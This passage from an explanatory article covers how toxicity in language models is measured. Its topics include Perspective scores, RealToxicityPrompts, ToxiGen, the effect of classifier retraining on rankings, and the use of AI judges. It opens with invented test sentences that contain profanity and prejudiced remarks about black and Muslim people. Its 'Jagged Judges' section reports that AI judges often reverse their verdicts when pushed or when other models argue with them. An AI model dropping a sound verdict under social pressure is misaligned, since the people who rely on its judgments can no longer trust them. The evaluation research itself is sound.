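| Sweary | "I saw the doctor and my foot still fucking hurts" | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Sweary | "I saw the doctor and she gave me some cream" | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sweary | "Our new neighbours are so damn kind" | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Sweary | "Our new neighbours are from Leeds" | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Polite | "I saw the doctor and asked for one who wasn't black" | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Polite | "I saw the doctor and he took my blood pressure" | 0.05 | 0.05 |
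| Polite | "Our new neighbours are Muslims, so we bought a stronger lock" | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Polite | "Our new neighbours are retired teachers" | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The sweary model's highest profanity scores are 0.90 for the first prompt and 0.70 for the second, so its expected maximum toxicity is 0.80. The next table gives all four figures, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Figure | Sweary model, profanity | Polite model, profanity | Sweary model, prejudice | Polite model, prejudice |
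|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity | 0.425 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Toxic fraction | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Toxicity probability | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Expected maximum toxicity | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The polite model looks much safer by the profanity score and much worse by the prejudice score, whichever figure the evaluator chooses. A classifier that detected both would give each model a toxicity probability of 100%, which would be accurate under a broad definition but wouldn't show that the models have different faults.

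### How the choice of figure matters

Two measures of toxicity can rank models differently even when both use the same classifier. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) used Perspective to score 62 models on prompts in 17 languages. In the languages with the fewest resources, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a higher average toxicity than bloomz-560m, a small multilingual model (0.216 against 0.163), but was less likely to produce at least one toxic text in ten tries (27% against 31%).

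Length also complicates the comparison. The small model's texts averaged 96 characters and GPT-3.5's averaged 524. Jain and colleagues suspect that the small model scored low partly because it wrote short, poor text. If Perspective scores only the first 501 characters, as Hartmann and colleagues report, it would also have left out the end of many GPT-3.5 texts.

Figures based on the worst continuation are very sensitive to false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags a share *e* of harmless texts, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of *k* harmless continuations is

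1 − (1 − *e*)ᵏ

If each of 25 harmless continuations has a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged as toxic, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. A model that never wrote anything toxic would therefore have a measured toxicity probability of about 40%. The real effect is probably smaller, because continuations of the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so the errors are not independent. But a definition that over-flags a topic or a dialect only slightly can still make a large difference to the published figure.

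### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the best-known set of prompts, *RealToxicityPrompts*. They used Perspective to score sentences from a collection of web pages and sampled 25,000 from each quarter of its 0-to-1 scale. The first half of each sentence became the prompt. By Perspective's scores, about 22,000 of the prompts were toxic and 77,000 were not.

Five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, each generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt. Their expected maximum toxicity was between 0.71 and 0.78 after toxic prompts. After non-toxic prompts, it was between 0.49 and 0.58, and the chance of at least one toxic continuation was between 44% and 60%.

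A model's expected maximum toxicity depends on how many texts it generates. With no prompt, GPT-2's was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100, so readers need to know the number of texts to interpret the score.

RealToxicityPrompts used Perspective to label its prompts and score the models' outputs, so it measures toxicity as Perspective defines it, by a comment's effect on readers. Gehman and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Perspective could bias the results towards particular words and miss subtler prejudice. The prompts' toxicity scores had a correlation of 0.43 with profanity but only 0.10 with mentions of minorities.

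The score still measures more than profanity. When the researchers stopped GPT-2 from writing any word on the list Google's engineers used to filter C4, its toxicity probability fell only from 88% to 81% after toxic prompts, and from 48% to 43% after non-toxic ones.

Three of the researchers also judged 100 of GPT-2's texts. They agreed with Perspective on 80% of these texts, compared with 88% for documents written by people. The samples are small, but Perspective was trained on people's comments, so it could plausibly work less well on a model's text.

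#### The same outputs scored by attribute

An experiment in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024) shows how the definition affects results on identical text. The paper tests SASA, a steering method, on Llama 2 7B with the most challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. It reports the probability of several Perspective attributes before steering and at the strongest setting.

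| Attribute | Before steering | After steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.97 | 0.45 | 54% |
| Profanity | 0.93 | 0.38 | 59% |
| Insult | 0.76 | 0.18 | 76% |
| Threat | 0.31 | 0.02 | 92% |
| Identity attack | 0.25 | 0.02 | 93% |

Before steering, the model was almost four times as likely to produce profanity as an identity attack. Steering removed a little over half of the measured profanity and nearly all of the measured identity attacks, so how well it appears to work depends on which of the two a developer is worried about. The result for identity attacks covers only those that Perspective recognises, and Perspective often misses politely worded ones.

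### Evaluation on ToxiGen

ToxiGen brings the measurement closer to a definition based on implied prejudice, because nearly all of its sentences about minorities are free of swearwords and slurs. *Eureka* (2024), an evaluation of large models, distinguishes two ways of using these sentences. In the discriminative test, the model decides whether a sentence is toxic. In the generative test, the model writes text and a classifier scores its toxicity. A high score is good in the first test and bad in the second, so a "ToxiGen score" is ambiguous unless the test is named.

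*PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) describes a typical generative test. The developers prompt each model with neutral and hostile examples from ToxiGen, then score the output with the classifier that accompanies the dataset. The prompts and the classifier come from the same project, so mistakes in its labels could affect both.

Developers of open models have reported toxicity results for several years. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that 23% of outputs from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 counted as toxic, compared with about 21% for its successor. The larger Llama 2 models produced toxic outputs more often. The developers suggest that Llama 2 did no better than its rivals because they had avoided filtering its training data aggressively.

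Google's reports give results on both benchmarks for the same models. The table shows average toxicity from *Gemma 2* (2024), where lower is better.

| Model | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2.5B | 7.03 | 29.64 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 8.04 | 38.75 |
| Gemma 2 2.6B | 8.16 | 48.32 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.25 | 39.30 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 8.84 | 38.42 |

The largest model is the worst of the five on RealToxicityPrompts and the second best on ToxiGen. The five models' scores are close on RealToxicityPrompts, but on ToxiGen the worst score is over 60% higher than the best. In the earlier *Gemma* (2024) report, Mistral 7B and the 7B Gemma model were also close on RealToxicityPrompts (8.44 and 7.90) but far apart on ToxiGen (61.77 and 39.59).

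Someone choosing between Mistral and Gemma would learn much more from ToxiGen. But the two benchmarks differ in their prompts as well as their definitions of toxicity, so these results can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. A difference as small as the one between 8.16 and 8.25 may also be noise.

For a third measurement of Gemma 2, Google had people read its answers to many adversarial requests and mark those that broke the company's safety policies. The six policies cover hate speech and harassment but not profanity, so our swearing model would pass. Google reports that Gemma 2 broke the policies significantly less often overall, but gives no separate rate for hate speech.

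Researchers still used the older measures in 2026. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability, and finds that models such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 gave toxic responses to toxic prompts more than 98% of the time. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) gave ToxiGen prompts to four small models that already had safety training, and between 34% and 40% of their responses counted as toxic. Both papers tested models far behind the current best.

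### When the classifier changes

A model's measured toxicity can change even if its text and the written definition stay the same. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, after Jigsaw had retrained Perspective. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. The paper reports a 49% drop in toxic prompts, but its counts (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give 46%.

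Many of the old scores were mistakes. "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and the opening of a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Neither prompt is toxic under any definition. Most of the prompts whose scores rose the most contained unusual swearwords, such as "fucktons", which the old version had apparently failed to detect. The new version may therefore have been better at detecting profanity and less likely to flag unfamiliar words.

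The change to Perspective made models look safer. In a separate summary of the research, Pozzobon (2023) reports that GPT-3's expected maximum toxicity after toxic prompts fell from 0.75 to 0.62, even though the continuations were the same. A researcher who compared a new model's newly computed score with GPT-3's published one would have mistaken the effect of the change to Perspective for an improvement in the new model.

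Rescoring only the continuations leaves the old "toxic" group of prompts unchanged, even though nearly half of them no longer count as toxic. Including those prompts makes the model's continuations of toxic prompts appear less toxic than they are.

Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of all 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old. The toxic fraction changed for only 13 models, but 24 changed rank, because a model's rank also depends on the other models' scores. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved the most, from 35th place to 23rd, as its toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090.

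A difference of 0.017 amounted to twelve places in the ranking because many models had almost the same score. The least toxic models hardly changed rank. The ranking was therefore good enough to separate the best models from the worst, but not to order models ranked next to each other.

HELM's figures are not comparable with those of Gehman and colleagues because HELM sampled five continuations of each prompt instead of 25, and used Perspective's score for the first flagged section of a text instead of the score for the whole text.

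Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their models' outputs, record the date of scoring, and rescore older outputs before comparing them with new ones. After Perspective closes, rescoring will require a different classifier.

### When the filter also grades the model

Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective's errors become invisible when developers use it both to filter training data and to evaluate the resulting model. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags sentence D ("I am a gay man") and passes sentence B, the remark about black doctors. The filter removes texts like D and keeps texts like B, so the trained model seldom mentions gay people and sometimes makes prejudiced remarks. The same classifier finds little to flag in the model's output, so the model gets a good score partly because of the filter's two mistakes.

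The circularity can also extend to training labels. Researchers have used Perspective's scores to label examples for detoxification methods such as DExperts, and then used Perspective to judge whether those methods worked.

Filtering training data with one tool and measuring the model with another doesn't guarantee that the measurement is independent of the filter. Jain and colleagues looked for toxic prompts in mC4, a multilingual relative of C4 filtered with the same word list. In nine of the languages, Perspective scored fewer than one in 10,000 of the texts as toxic. A model trained on such data would probably get low toxicity scores from Perspective, even though Perspective wasn't used to filter the data.

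The argument is logically sound, but how often the problem occurs is less clear. Hartmann and colleagues gave each paper in their survey only one label, so we can't tell from their counts (29 for filtering and 61 for evaluating language models) how many papers used Perspective for both. They also describe their work as a position paper with no new experiment, and say their claims about circularity rest on qualitative evidence and a literature search.

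Some researchers, including Welbl and colleagues and Longpre and colleagues, have used Perspective in both roles. But Welbl and colleagues' human raters exposed many of the false alarms, so researchers will miss these errors only if they rely on a single tool. Having people independently rate a small sample may be enough to reveal the errors, provided the raters don't use the same definition as the tool.

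### What replaces Perspective

Evaluators who used Perspective now have three main alternatives, apart from Detoxify and similar classifiers.

**Moderation services with fixed categories** work much as Perspective did. OpenAI's free service has 13 categories, which users can't change. Hartmann and colleagues add that OpenAI may replace the model behind the service's "latest" label at any time, so scores could change as Perspective's did.

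**Guard models** are language models trained for moderation, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. They apply a written policy that often covers safety in general, not only toxicity. Jain and colleagues compared Llama Guard with Perspective and concluded that safety and toxicity are related but distinct. For example, polite instructions for a burglary are unsafe but not toxic.

**Model judges** are general-purpose language models that assess a text against a given policy. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) gives its judge a definition of toxicity and a scale from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (severely toxic). The definition includes biased statements about protected groups, but counts profanity only when used "in an offensive manner". A response with "slight informality" can still score 2.

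Whoever writes the prompt for a guard model or model judge decides what counts as toxic. *Jagged Judges* prints two policies that define it differently. The policy for AEGIS, a safety dataset, lists swearwords as harmful even when the speaker doesn't mean to act on them. The policy for ToxiGen doesn't mention profanity in general but covers stereotypes, coded language and insults based on identity. The table applies the wording of both policies and the 1-to-5 prompt to three of the test sentences.

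| Policy | A. Mosquito bites | B. Black doctors | F. "You are a worthless idiot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Harmful | Harmful | Probably harmful |
| ToxiGen | Not toxic | Toxic | Not covered |
| 1-to-5 prompt | 1 or 2 | Probably 3 or more | 4 |

A judge that followed the AEGIS policy would rate both models in the invented example as toxic, while one that followed the ToxiGen policy would rate only the polite one as toxic. In practice, a judge may not follow its policy so closely, because models tend to apply some of their own definition of toxicity regardless of the prompt. An evaluator should therefore publish the full prompt, the judge's name and version, and its settings, as Hartmann and colleagues recommend. They also prefer human labels for new evaluations where possible.

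#### How stable the verdicts are

*Jagged Judges*, published in August 2026, tested whether nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed their verdicts. The table shows how often they did so on ToxiGen, with 100 sentences for each kind of scale.

| Test | Toxic or not toxic | Five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same request | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Adding random characters to ignore | 8.3% | 1.8% |
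| Swapping the order of two opposing arguments | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Asking "Are you sure?" over ten turns | 18.8% | 10.2% |
| Claiming that three reviewers disagree, over ten turns | 25.1% | 19.3% |
| Having other models argue against the verdict | 68.6% | 62.4% |

For the last row, three models argued against each verdict in separate conversations of up to ten turns, and a changed verdict in any conversation counted. On the five-point scale, most one-point changes didn't count, which partly explains the lower figures.

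The first three rows matter most for measuring toxicity, because evaluators normally ask a judge once and don't argue with it. The verdicts in those rows seem fairly stable. The researchers chose borderline sentences, so verdicts on ordinary text would probably change less often. On another dataset, with two possible verdicts, the rates of change were 5 to 13 percentage points lower for a random sample in every condition except persistent argument by other models.

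Small inconsistencies should have little effect on average toxicity, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. They could have more effect on a figure based on the worst of 25 continuations, because a single mistaken judgment can change it.

Arguing with a judge did not generally bring its verdicts closer to the datasets' reference labels. Across the five datasets with such labels, 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted pressure moved away from the label, as did 70% of the changes made when other models argued with the judge. On ToxiGen's five-point scale, however, 58% of the changes moved towards the label when the judge was told that three reviewers disagreed.

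Even a word list always gives the same text the same verdict, so stability alone doesn't make a judge good. The most useful warning sign in *Jagged Judges* was disagreement among the nine judges before anyone challenged them. The smaller the majority for a verdict, the more likely the judges were to change it later (an average rank correlation of about −0.59). An evaluator could therefore give several models the same policy and send the texts they disagree on to human raters.
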